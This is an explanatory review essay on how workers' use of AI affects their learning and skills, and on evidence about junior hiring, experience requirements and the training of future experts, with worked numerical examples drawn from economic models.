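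*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one centaur who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Among the self-automators, 44% accepted the AI's output unchanged.

The conclusions about skill are based on recordings of nearly 5,000 interactions with the AI and on follow-up interviews, which show what the consultants did and what they believed they had learned. The researchers describe no test of what anyone could do afterwards without AI, so "upskilling" here is a judgment about what this way of working probably teaches. That judgment is reasonable, since someone who never looks at an analysis is unlikely to learn from it.

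Centaurs made the most accurate recommendations, but this measured their performance with AI, and they may also have known more about business to begin with. Cyborgs sometimes asked the AI to check its own work and then believed its confident defence of a wrong answer.

### Why people's own choices prove little

Every consultant had the same tools, task and instructions, so the three types reflect differences between people rather than differences in design. The same is true of the patterns among the programmers and students who had AI.

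Suppose 20 programmers use an AI assistant that has no effect on learning. Ten are strong and would score 70% on a quiz, and ten are weak and would score 40%. Eight of the strong programmers and two of the weak ones ask the AI for explanations, while the others have it write their code. Those who ask for explanations average 64%, and the others average 46%. This 18-point gap exists only because more of the strong programmers chose to ask for explanations, so requiring everyone to ask would not change anyone's score.

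The programmers who kept asking the AI to fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest. Their reliance on the AI may be why they learned little, but they may also have relied on it because they didn't understand Trio and got stuck.

In Franco's experiment, written guidance reduced how often students pasted questions into the AI, but it didn't raise their exam scores. This was despite the fact that students who copied and pasted heavily scored below the average for students without AI. Either the guidance changed too little, or pasting was mostly a sign of other problems.

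In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, players who explained their reasoning to the AI in at least 40% of their messages later held about 1.8 more discs per game without AI than people who had never had AI help. No other group in that comparison did reliably better or worse. Explaining your reasoning may well help you learn, but people who do it without being asked may also be the ones who think hardest about the game.

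Even sorting people by how they used ChatGPT is unreliable. The research assistant counted seven students who used it only to write for them, while a language model that read the same conversations counted 18. In Contractor and Reyes' July 2026 version, 32% of AI users were in this category, compared with 9% in the October version. The seven students had answered 43% of questions correctly before they started, compared with 27% for those who used ChatGPT for explanations. A weak start therefore doesn't explain why their advantage faded, but chance might, because the group was so small.

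### What the better outcomes have in common

People who learned well with AI tended to try the problem themselves, ask for explanations, or check their understanding. The evidence is stronger for some of these habits than for others.

There is some experimental support for trying the problem yourself, because pupils using GPT Tutor had to do some of the work to get an answer. There is similar support for checking your understanding, because Maier and colleagues' feedback prompted people to do so and their scores rose. The evidence for asking for explanations comes more from people who chose to ask, including those in Liu and colleagues' experiments who wanted hints and later did about as well as people without AI.

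*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* recommends tools that encourage users to try a task first, delay their help or give partial hints. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already have learning modes that ask guiding questions. For companies, Kellogg suggests letting new employees try out AI during their induction and giving them feedback on the results. Later, the software could show how uncertain the AI is, or ask employees a few questions before they start a conversation with it. These ideas are sensible, but the consultant study didn't test them.

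A company can't rely on a rule alone to stop people from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to make sure people complied in later rounds.

A company could also divide the work differently without changing the tool. A junior employee could write the first draft and have the AI criticise it, or the AI could write the draft and the junior could explain it to a senior colleague. None of these experiments randomly assigned employees to such arrangements and then tested their skills months later. An experiment that did so would give employers the most useful evidence.

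Learning also takes time. The programmers who asked for explanations of their code took about 24 minutes, almost a quarter longer than the delegators, who took 19.5. They learned as much as programmers without AI, who averaged 23 minutes, but saved no time. Those who asked only about concepts finished sooner, in 22 minutes.

The students who had ChatGPT write for them spent about 15% less time overall than those who used it for explanations, and about a third less on reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI lowered exam results mainly for those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI scored just as well.

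Extra time doesn't help by itself, though. The programmers who had the AI repeatedly fix their code took 31 minutes and learned the least. Programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but did no better on the quiz.

A manager who sees only the finished code would probably prefer the delegators, who were the fastest, ran into few or no errors, and handed in working programs. The difference in what they had learned would appear only when something broke and they had to find out why.

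## Are employers that use AI asking for more skill or less?

American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs in which AI can do much of the work, and in software development they have also started asking for more experience. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. In other occupations, the evidence on skill requirements is mixed, and hardly any of it includes how firms have deployed AI.

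### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked employment by age and occupation after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They revised the paper in August 2026 and summarised the new results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

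Their comparison relies on exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work people could do in half the time or less with a language model. The table sets the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at 100 in November 2022:

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%, since 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15% by the same measure. The first version of the paper reported a fall of about 13%, which is now out of date. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs in the economy as a whole. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay has changed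 much less than employment.

Exposure doesn't measure adoption. A bookkeeper counts as exposed even if her employer has never bought an AI tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the mode of use with data on what people do with AI in each occupation. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to have AI do the task for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people tend to work with AI.

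That is some evidence that the mode matters for jobs, but the label applies to the whole occupation. If one call centre has AI draft replies and another has AI send them, both get the same label.

A chart from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) includes customer service among the AI-exposed occupations in which employment fell for young workers but held steady or grew for older ones. Yet new customer-support agents were among the workers whom an AI assistant helped most.

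### Firms that advertise for people to bring in AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified which firms had adopted generative AI. They searched almost 200 million American job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out jobs that involved building generative AI into a firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025. Only 10,433 of the 281,111 firms were adopters, but they accounted for 16% of employment in the sample.

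Hosseini and Lichtinger counted junior and senior staff using LinkedIn profiles, which the data company Revelio Labs sorts by seniority. In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and stayed on that trend. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also gives a fall of about 9%.

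Only about one in twenty of the "adopters" in those two comparisons had posted an AI job by the start of 2023, so the decline began before most of them had adopted AI by this measure. A third comparison avoids this problem by measuring from each firm's own first AI advertisement. In that comparison, junior employment begins to fall after about two quarters and is 8% lower after eight.

As in the payroll data, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell mainly because they hired fewer juniors. Juniors at these firms became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but hiring fell by more than departures did.

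The measure misses firms whose employees use ChatGPT without any company project. It also doesn't capture how a firm deploys AI, so a firm that hires an engineer to build a drafting assistant for juniors counts the same as one that hires an engineer to replace their work. To see how AI is used, Hosseini and Lichtinger took data on conversations with Claude from Anthropic's Economic Index. Automation made up more than half of the conversations they could classify in occupations with mostly junior staff, compared with 40% in occupations with mostly senior staff. These figures again describe occupations, not firms.

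### How help for juniors can mean fewer juniors

An AI tool can make juniors more productive and still reduce the number a firm wants. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model separates three effects.

Suppose a law firm needs 400 hours of junior work a week, enough for ten juniors working 40 hours each. AI takes over 80 of those hours completely. It also makes juniors 25% faster at the rest, so the remaining 320 hours of work take 256. The firm now needs 6.4 juniors. To keep all ten busy, it would have to give them 144 hours of other work a week, either by passing down tasks that senior lawyers used to do or by finding more clients. The model allows tasks to be passed down but holds the firm's output fixed.

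Experiments in which everyone keeps the same tasks can show only how much faster people work, so their results don't conflict with a fall in junior hiring.

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for the other two effects in job advertisements from 1,000 firms. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI could do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs after ChatGPT's release. The tasks most exposed to AI declined by about 15 to 17 percentage points more than the least exposed, though the estimate is only marginally significant. Advertisements for senior jobs showed no such change. Tasks that had mostly belonged to senior staff did not become more common in junior advertisements.

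If many firms had used AI to let juniors take on harder work, some senior tasks should have moved into junior jobs. Instead, these adopters seem to have removed work from junior jobs without replacing it with senior work. The advertisements run only to early 2025, so they don't show what firms have done with the much stronger models since.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring in occupations that score high on exposure to AI.

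Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested this with monthly claims for unemployment insurance. People in occupations exposed to AI usually claim less often than others, but that gap began to shrink in early 2022 and then tracked interest rates. In a statistical model that leaves out interest rates, ChatGPT's release appears to have a large effect on exposed workers. That effect almost disappears when the model allows exposed jobs to respond differently to interest rates.

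Unemployment claims alone are a poor test of the payroll findings, because graduates who can't find a job usually can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates did, and the gap appeared months before ChatGPT's release.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior advertisements in exposed occupations fell much more than senior ones, but that the gap opened in 2021–22 and its trend did not change when ChatGPT came out. Differences in how well occupations suited remote work could explain the gap. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, summarise work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that junior and senior advertisements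 in highly exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they account for interest rates and remote work, and when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs were already back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, so the later fall did more than reverse a hiring boom. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

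Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors and seniors within the same industry and quarter, which should remove shocks that hit a whole industry. They also found that juniors at adopters had not been more sensitive than others to unexpected changes in interest rates. But their industry categories are so broad that a software company that hired too many people in 2021 is in the same sector as a newspaper publisher. Adopters are also about five times as large as other firms on average.

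The speed of the decline is also hard to explain, because few firms can have automated much junior work by early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, since that is cheaper than hiring people and dismissing them later. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do came to expect more automation, but they did not change their hiring plans to match.

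Generative AI probably didn't start the decline, which began too early, but it may have made it worse afterwards. Frank and colleagues' data on new jobs end in December 2024 and their unemployment data in October 2025, so neither covers the widening gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for 2026. That widening is also uncertain. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis. They describe the pattern as suggestive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

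Studies outside the United States also disagree. A Swedish study led by Lodefalk (2026) compared workers within the same employers and found that, after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs. This is consistent with what Hosseini and Lichtinger report. In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in early-career employment.

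AI has probably contributed to the fall in junior hiring in the United States, especially since 2024, but nobody has reliably estimated how much.

### More experience for the same job title

Job advertisements show what employers require of workers, which employment figures do not. The clearest evidence of a rising requirement comes from software. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that the average experience required in American advertisements for software developers rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later.

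Practically all of the increase in the average experience requirement came from employers asking for more experience under the same job title, rather than advertising for more "principal engineers" and fewer "software engineers". Westby and colleagues calculated that the average would still have risen by about 0.35 years if the mix of job titles had stayed the same.

Over the same year, vacancies asking for three years of experience or less fell by 14 to 15% relative to those asking for four or more. This overlaps with the first finding, because if an employer changes "three years" to "four years" in an advertisement for the same software engineering post, the study counts one fewer junior vacancy and one more senior vacancy.

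Modestino also worked on the Great Recession study, which showed that employers raise their requirements when more people are looking for work. That could have happened here, since software hiring was cooling after the pandemic boom. Westby and colleagues respond that junior vacancies fell by 11 to 13% more in software than in other computer and mathematical occupations, and that mechanical engineering showed no break. These comparisons make a general slump in technical hiring a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out a slump specific to software, which may have had the biggest boom. The relative fall in junior vacancies was larger at the biggest firms, about 20% compared with 13% elsewhere. Big firms tend to adopt AI sooner, but some of them may also have over-hired.

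The mix of employers could also matter. If start-ups that used to hire beginners stopped advertising, the average requirement in ads for "software engineer" would rise even if no firm changed its standard.

Learning to build AI doesn't seem to have protected junior developers. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior vacancies that required skills in AI or machine learning fell from 1,915 to 1,029 a month, while senior ones fell only from 4,338 to 3,934. Westby and colleagues conclude that the remaining junior jobs moved towards communication, problem solving and attention to detail. The evidence for communication is weak, because junior jobs' share of the vacancies asking for it had been falling so fast before ChatGPT that the study's method predicted a share of zero for November 2023. Any actual share would therefore look like a large increase.

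Employers might also raise their requirements because AI makes applicants harder to tell apart. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI gives everyone's work the same boost. A good report then reveals less about its writer, so employers rely more on degrees and other credentials. Requirements rise even if the job needs no more skill. Chen and Meng call this prediction untested, but it is a reason not to assume that every stricter job advertisement reflects harder work.

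### Different jobs, or the same jobs rewritten

Wang and colleagues studied 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, including jobs outside software. They used one language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and another to classify each task by whether AI could at least halve the time it took. For example, an advertisement for a technical consultant scored 0.87 out of 1, and one for a retail sales associate scored 0.07.

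Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. The average can fall because firms advertise a different mix of jobs or because they rewrite the same ones. Suppose a firm advertises 60 copywriting jobs with an exposure of 0.8 and 40 sales jobs with an exposure of 0.2, for an average of 0.56. If it later advertises 40 copywriting jobs and 60 sales jobs, and rewrites the copywriting jobs so that their exposure is 0.7, the average falls to 0.40.

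| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different jobs | (−0.2 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) | −0.12 |
| Rewritten jobs | 0.6 × (−0.1) | −0.06 |
| Both at once | (−0.2) × (−0.1) | +0.02 |
| Total | | −0.16 |

The last effect corrects for the fact that the firm rewrote jobs it now advertises less often.

From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the fall in exposure came from employers advertising different jobs and 39.5% from employers rewriting existing ones. The rest came from both at once. Among senior advertisements, the shift to different jobs accounted for 71% of the fall. Junior advertisements changed in both ways.

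The rewriting is more informative about skill requirements than the shift between occupations, which could easily come from interest rates. It also means a count of vacancies misses much of what has changed. But lower exposure doesn't by itself show whether a job has become harder. If an employer removes market analysis from a marketing assistant's job and leaves event set-up, both exposure and the skill required fall. If the employer instead removes routine emails and leaves negotiation with suppliers, exposure falls but the average difficulty of the work rises. The study also has no data on which of these firms used AI.

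A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, comes closer to testing automation against augmentation. Demand for labour fell and skill requirements became simpler in occupations prone to automation, while demand rose and skill requirements became more complex in those prone to augmentation.

This supports the idea that the mode of use matters, but the effects are the opposite of those in Xu and colleagues' model, where automating juniors' work raises the skill requirement and assisting them usually lowers it. The results compare whole occupations by what AI could do there, while the model concerns one firm's choice, so they don't refute it. An occupation "prone to automation" may be one where AI can do both the hardest tasks and the easy ones. Still, the results are the most relevant comparison, and they give reason to doubt the model's predictions about hiring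 standards across the economy.

Althoff and Reichardt's finding that employers advertised for less expertise in occupations AI was likely to simplify also seems to conflict with the rise in experience required for software jobs. Both could be true, because an employer can describe simpler work and still demand an extra year of experience if enough experienced people apply.

### Which skills do adopters want?

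In *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied 8.4 million job advertisements from 596 public companies in the United States. Each company had advertised at least one job that mentioned generative AI or a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot. The companies advertised 34,584 such jobs, more than half in computing and mathematics.

These jobs put more emphasis on cognitive skills, such as problem solving and critical thinking, than otherwise similar jobs did. This may be because firms introduced AI first in work that already needed those skills. Gulati and colleagues looked for change by comparing types of job that came to mention AI with other types in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the emphasis on social skills fell by 4.5% and on computer skills by 8.8%, while the emphasis on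 cognitive skills did not change significantly.

The fall in social skills is statistically clear but tiny. Gulati and colleagues measure emphasis as a share of all the skills listed, and social skills initially made up only about 3%. If each advertisement lists 20 skills, a 4.5% fall means one fewer social skill in about every 35 advertisements. Gulati and colleagues suspect that people who use AI need to consult colleagues less, which may explain the fall, but it is too small to show that firms are deskilling these jobs. It also fits poorly with Westby and colleagues' finding that junior developers need to communicate more, although the two studies cover different jobs.

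*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries instead of job advertisements. Only 12% of the workers used generative AI in their jobs, and national figures ranged from under 3% to about a quarter. People who use AI may work in jobs that were changing anyway, so Henseke compared similar occupations across countries with different levels of adoption. The comparison showed no clear effect of AI adoption on whether workers had lost old tasks or gained new ones.

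Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and the questions about changing tasks were about new technology in general. With so few users, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Adoption has risen a great deal since then.

Whether employers promote AI may matter too. Henseke cites Danish research in which about 8% of chatbot users had new tasks because of AI, compared with 17% in workplaces where the employer actively promoted its use. Employers that promote AI may differ in other ways that explain the gap, but a survey that measures only whether people use AI would miss it.

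### Freelancers who check

Freelancers feel changes in demand quickly because clients hire them one job at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2%, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites a study in which demand fell sharply for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, but rose by 24% for machine-learning programming.

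Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that the work itself is also changing. Clients have AI write the first draft, notice that it reads like AI or contains mistakes, and hire a freelancer to fix it for less than they used to pay for original work. Translators went through this earlier, when agencies began paying them a reduced rate to correct machine translations. Rajpal expects freelancers to lose their skills through lack of practice, and then lose the checking work too as AI improves.

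The argument rests partly on interviews that Rajpal has not yet published, and no test shows that these freelancers have become less skilled. The translation example is more solid, and it shows that pay can be a misleading measure of skill. Spotting a fluent mistranslation can take more care than translating the sentence from scratch, but clients who believe that almost anyone can check a translation will pay little for checking, even when it is hard.

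A client who buys one corrected article and can't read the original language may never find out whether the checker missed errors, though a firm that employs its checkers may eventually learn which of them do. Clients may therefore be unwilling to pay for skilled checking even when the work requires it, and freelancers who have that skill may leave for better-paid work.

### Telling fewer juniors from a higher standard

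A fall in junior employment is compatible with any change in the skill that employers require of juniors:

| What the firm does | Number of juniors | Standard for each junior |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI do simple work and hires fewer of the same kind of people | Falls | Same |
| Has AI do simple work and hires people who can check it | Falls | Rises |
| Gives juniors an assistant and hires fewer, less knowledgeable people | Falls | Falls |
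| Hires as many as before but picks the most experienced applicants | Same | Rises |

The first three firms would look alike in payroll data, but one result from Hosseini and Lichtinger helps a little to tell them apart. They ranked universities by prestige and found that employment at adopters fell most for juniors from mid-ranked universities, and less for those from the most and least prestigious ones. If firms had simply raised their standards, graduates of the least prestigious universities should have fared worst. But a university's prestige is a rough guide to what a graduate knows, and some firms may have kept these graduates because they cost less.

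Mixing different deployments can also hide their effects. Suppose 50 firms have AI do the easy work and ask for six months more experience, while another 50 give juniors an AI assistant and ask for six months less. A study that records only whether firms use AI would find no average effect on requirements, although all 100 firms changed theirs.

To separate the effect of design from that of intensity, researchers would need data on both, and on hiring standards, from the same workplaces. He and colleagues had no hiring data for the software company they studied. ADP has data on whom firms employ but not on what their AI does. AI companies can see whether users delegate a task or work through it with the model, but not the skills of the people those users' employers hire next.

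A useful dataset would list, for each workplace and month:

- which tasks the AI does, whether it does them alone or helps a person, and who checks the result
- how many employees use it and for what share of their work
- what the employer asked for in each advertisement, and the experience and test results of the people it hired and rejected
- how many juniors and experts it employed, and how many people applied.

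Job advertisements alone don't show how much skill employers require, because employers often hire people who fall short of what they asked for. Records of rejected applicants would show the real minimum, and the number of applicants would show whether a firm raised its standard only because it had plenty of people to choose from.

Researchers could then compare workplaces that differ in design but not in intensity, or the other way round. But firms that choose to automate may have had different hiring plans from the start. A company with many similar branches could avoid that problem by randomly giving half of them a system that drafts replies to customers and the other half a system that sends them. It would have to let each branch set its own hiring standard and wait a year or two for a difference to appear, since branches may hire only a few people a year.

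## If juniors do less of the work, how are experts trained?

Most experts start out doing junior work, so a firm that gives this work to AI may run short of experts later. People still have to check the AI's output, and much of the knowledge they need for that comes from having done the work. Economists have built several models of this problem. Some of the best field evidence comes from surgical robots, which are not generative AI but reduced trainees' practice in a similar way.

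A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose juniors at a tax office need 10 years to become partners, and partners then stay for 20. If the office stops hiring juniors in 2026, it saves their pay at once and still gets new partners until about 2036. After that, it loses a twentieth of its partners every year. If it then starts hiring juniors again, it has to wait another 10 years for them to become partners.

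Hiring fewer juniors isn't enough to cause a shortage of experts. An office with 100 juniors and 30 partners needs only one or two new partners a year, and if no juniors left early, ten would finish their training each year. With half as many junior posts, it could still replace every partner who retires, though it would have fewer candidates to choose from. The greater danger is that the juniors it does hire stop learning.

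### Surgeons who mostly watched

In open surgery, a resident (a surgeon in training) operates side by side with a senior surgeon. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon controls the arms from a console and can do the whole operation alone. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) reports that a resident is lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in a four-hour robotic procedure. The senior surgeon knows that the resident needs practice but would be slower and make more mistakes.

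For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane spent two years observing surgical training at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. Residents usually learn by gradually doing more of the operation. This worked well in open surgery but not in robotic surgery, where only a minority of residents became competent. Those who did had specialised early, at the expense of their general training, and operated with less supervision than the rules required. Some urology residents sought out senior surgeons who knew less about the robot and so let them do more.

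More recent measurements suggest that the problem persists. Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, used the robot's records from 59 lung operations in 2022 and 2023. Senior trainees accounted for 23% of the time spent using the instruments and junior trainees for 2%, even though every operation had a second console for the trainee, meant to make the work easy to share. The study covers one hospital, has no comparison with open surgery, and counts some trainees who were only visiting the department. It also didn't test how skilled the trainees became.

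Beane also describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank that used software to help value companies. Junior analysts pulled the raw reports and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them alone. This saved the partners time, but the juniors no longer learned how to value a company. One group ignored the new practice and did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and made mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. They also found that different software packages' valuations of the same company sometimes differed by billions of dollars.

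Both groups had the same kind of software, so the difference in what juniors learned came from how each group divided the work. The groups may have differed in other ways, and this is a single case.

### How skill grows and fades

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a worker who is less capable than the AI system she works with but has to take over when it fails. The firm chooses her engagement, h, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of the work goes through her instead of being left to the AI. The AI fails with probability π, so its reliability is 1 − π.

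The gap between her skill and the AI's capability can shrink or grow. In one period, she closes this share of it:

φhπ(1 − π) − γ(1 − h)(1 − π)

The first part is learning, and φ sets how fast she learns. The second part is the skill she loses when the AI works without her, and γ sets how fast she loses it. If the firm engages her fully, h is 1, she loses no skill, and she closes φπ(1 − π) of the gap, which is the most she can close in one period.

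The table uses values from one of the paper's examples, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3:

| AI reliability | Largest share of the gap she can close | With φ = 0.5 | Growth of the gap if she is not engaged | Engagement needed to keep her skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25φ | 12.5% | 15% | 55% |
| 80% | 0.16φ | 8% | 24% | 75% |
| 95% | 0.0475φ | 2.4% | 28.5% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.0099φ | 0.5% | 29.7% | 98% |

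Learning slows down when the AI is highly reliable because Singh and colleagues assume that a worker needs to see it both succeed and fail. She can learn from its good output when it succeeds, and she has to do the task herself when it fails. An AI that is 50% reliable gives her plenty of both, but one that is 95% reliable leaves her only one case in 20 to practise on.

Engaging her also lowers output now, since the AI does the work better than she does. So if she can't leave for another firm, her employer engages her only as insurance against later failures. A more reliable AI makes this insurance less valuable and her skill harder to maintain.

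The model is much more reliable about whether the gap grows or shrinks than about how fast. In another of the paper's examples, φ is 3.4, γ is 0.011 and the AI is 95% reliable. A fully engaged worker then closes 16% of the gap in one period, while the gap grows by only 1% for a worker who isn't engaged.

A firm may not notice that its employees are losing skill. UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes a company whose accountants came to depend on automated software. The company discovered the loss of skill only when a client spotted errors in reports the accountants had prepared by hand.

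### When more help lowers output

Lost skill can eventually hurt a firm more than the AI helps it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows when this happens in a model where people choose how much effort to put in based on what is worthwhile for them today, without considering their future skill.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A novice produces 10 units, which takes ten hours of her own work, of AI help, or of both together. Beyond ten hours, each hour of AI help adds 0.4 units. An expert produces 14 units, plus 0.4 for each hour of AI help. Every year, 21% of novices who do all ten hours themselves become experts, and this share falls by two percentage points for each hour the AI takes over. Meanwhile, 10% of experts lose their skill and become novices again. In the long run, the workforce settles as follows:

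| Hours of AI help | Novice's own hours | Experts in the workforce | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 68% | 12.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 52% | 13.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 9% | 10.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 9% | 14.7 |

More AI help never lowers the output of a novice or an expert. But average output falls as help rises from five to ten hours, because fewer novices become experts. Once novices do none of the work themselves, better AI can't reduce their practice any further, so it raises average output again.

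Output falls only if skill depends strongly on effort and fades fast enough. Aouad and colleagues consider such a fall unlikely for basic skills that people rarely lose, and more likely for advanced or newly learned ones.

Unreliable AI can also lower output without anyone losing skill. For example, an AI system might be able to do all of a ten-hour report but fail one time in ten. The worker has to decide how much to do herself before she knows whether it has failed. She could guarantee a complete report by writing it all herself. Leaving it to the AI lowers output by a tenth on average but saves her ten hours, and she may well think that a good trade. In the model, a more proficient AI always raises output in tasks where the benefit of extra work tails off more and more slowly, instead of stopping abruptly as it does in this example.

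### The price of paying attention

Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor study firms that have to pay workers to check AI output. In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Shumsky and Taylor explain that the worst AI for a firm is one whose quality falls between bad and perfect. Workers are tempted to pass on its output unread because they don't bear the full consequences of an error. They do check an AI that they know is bad, and a perfect one doesn't need checking.

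A simplified example, which is not from the paper, shows how a better AI can then reduce profit. Checking the AI's output takes effort that a worker values at $10, and the firm pays her a bonus if the output is right. She still gets the bonus if she skips the check and the AI is right, so checking is worthwhile for her only if the bonus is at least $10 divided by the AI's error rate. An error that nobody catches costs the firm $1,000.

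| AI reliability | Cost of paying for checks | Expected cost of not checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | $500 | Check, $20 |
| 80% | $50 | $200 | Check, $50 |
| 90% | $100 | $100 | Either, $100 |
| 95% | $200 | $50 | Don't check, $50 |
| 99% | $1,000 | $10 | Don't check, $10 |

As the AI's reliability rises from 50% to 90%, the firm's cost of catching each error goes up fivefold. Above 90%, the firm saves money by not checking, but its workers lose the practice that checking gave them. If an error cost $100,000 instead, the firm would keep checking until the AI was right 99% of the time.

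This fits Shumsky and Taylor's model of which firms tolerate skill loss. Firms may rely on AI with little oversight where the work is simple and of low value, as in many call centres, but they have good reason to keep their experts where the work is valuable, as in healthcare. For very complex work, the workforce in their model tends to be either non-experts who rely on AI or experts who stay fully engaged, with little in between. Making lost skills easier to relearn can backfire, because people are less attentive when they know they can catch up later.

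### Who pays for training?

A firm that trains its workers may not get the benefit. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that a worker with generally useful skills can take them to another employer, so her employer has to pay her what those skills are worth or lose her. Either way, the firm can't recover the cost of training. Becker concluded that trainees would pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned.

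Singh and colleagues find the same problem in their model when workers can move between two firms. In one example, one of two identical firms keeps its workers fully engaged. The other leaves everything to the AI, later hires people its rival trained, and earns 3.6% more per worker. Mobility doesn't always reduce training, because workers who care about their future may choose the firm that teaches them more. But firms then compete mainly for people who are already nearly as good as the AI, so beginners benefit little.

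Professional firms have traditionally avoided Becker's problem by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate can no longer pay for her training that way.

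Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when the bargain survives. They compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio of the first to the second is above e (about 2.72), training a junior is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. An associate works unpaid for T years, then leaves fully trained and produces 100 units a year for herself. Money loses 10% of its value for each year she has to wait. She can also leave early and live on what she already knows. At the start, the partner therefore can't teach her more than 100 × e^(−0.1T) units' worth, or she would leave at once. As she gets closer to the end, the partner can safely teach her more. In today's money, the partner's total profit is

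T × 100 × e^(−0.1T)

This is highest when T is 10, which means that the associate starts at 100/e, or about 37 units. If the AI can do only work worth less than that, it takes nothing from the partner, who would have taught her that much on the first day anyway. Otherwise, she is useful only above the AI's level, and the training gets shorter:

| AI alone | Trained lawyer | Ratio | Years of training | Partner's profit |
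|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | – | 10 | 368 |
| 30 | 100 | 3.3 | 10 | 368 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 179 |
| 50 | 200 | 4 | 10 | 736 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 6.9 | 693 |

AI threatens apprenticeships when it gets better at junior work without making experts much more productive. If the ratio is below e, training is no longer guaranteed to be worthwhile, but it still can be, as the last row shows. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this a race between the floor and the ceiling.

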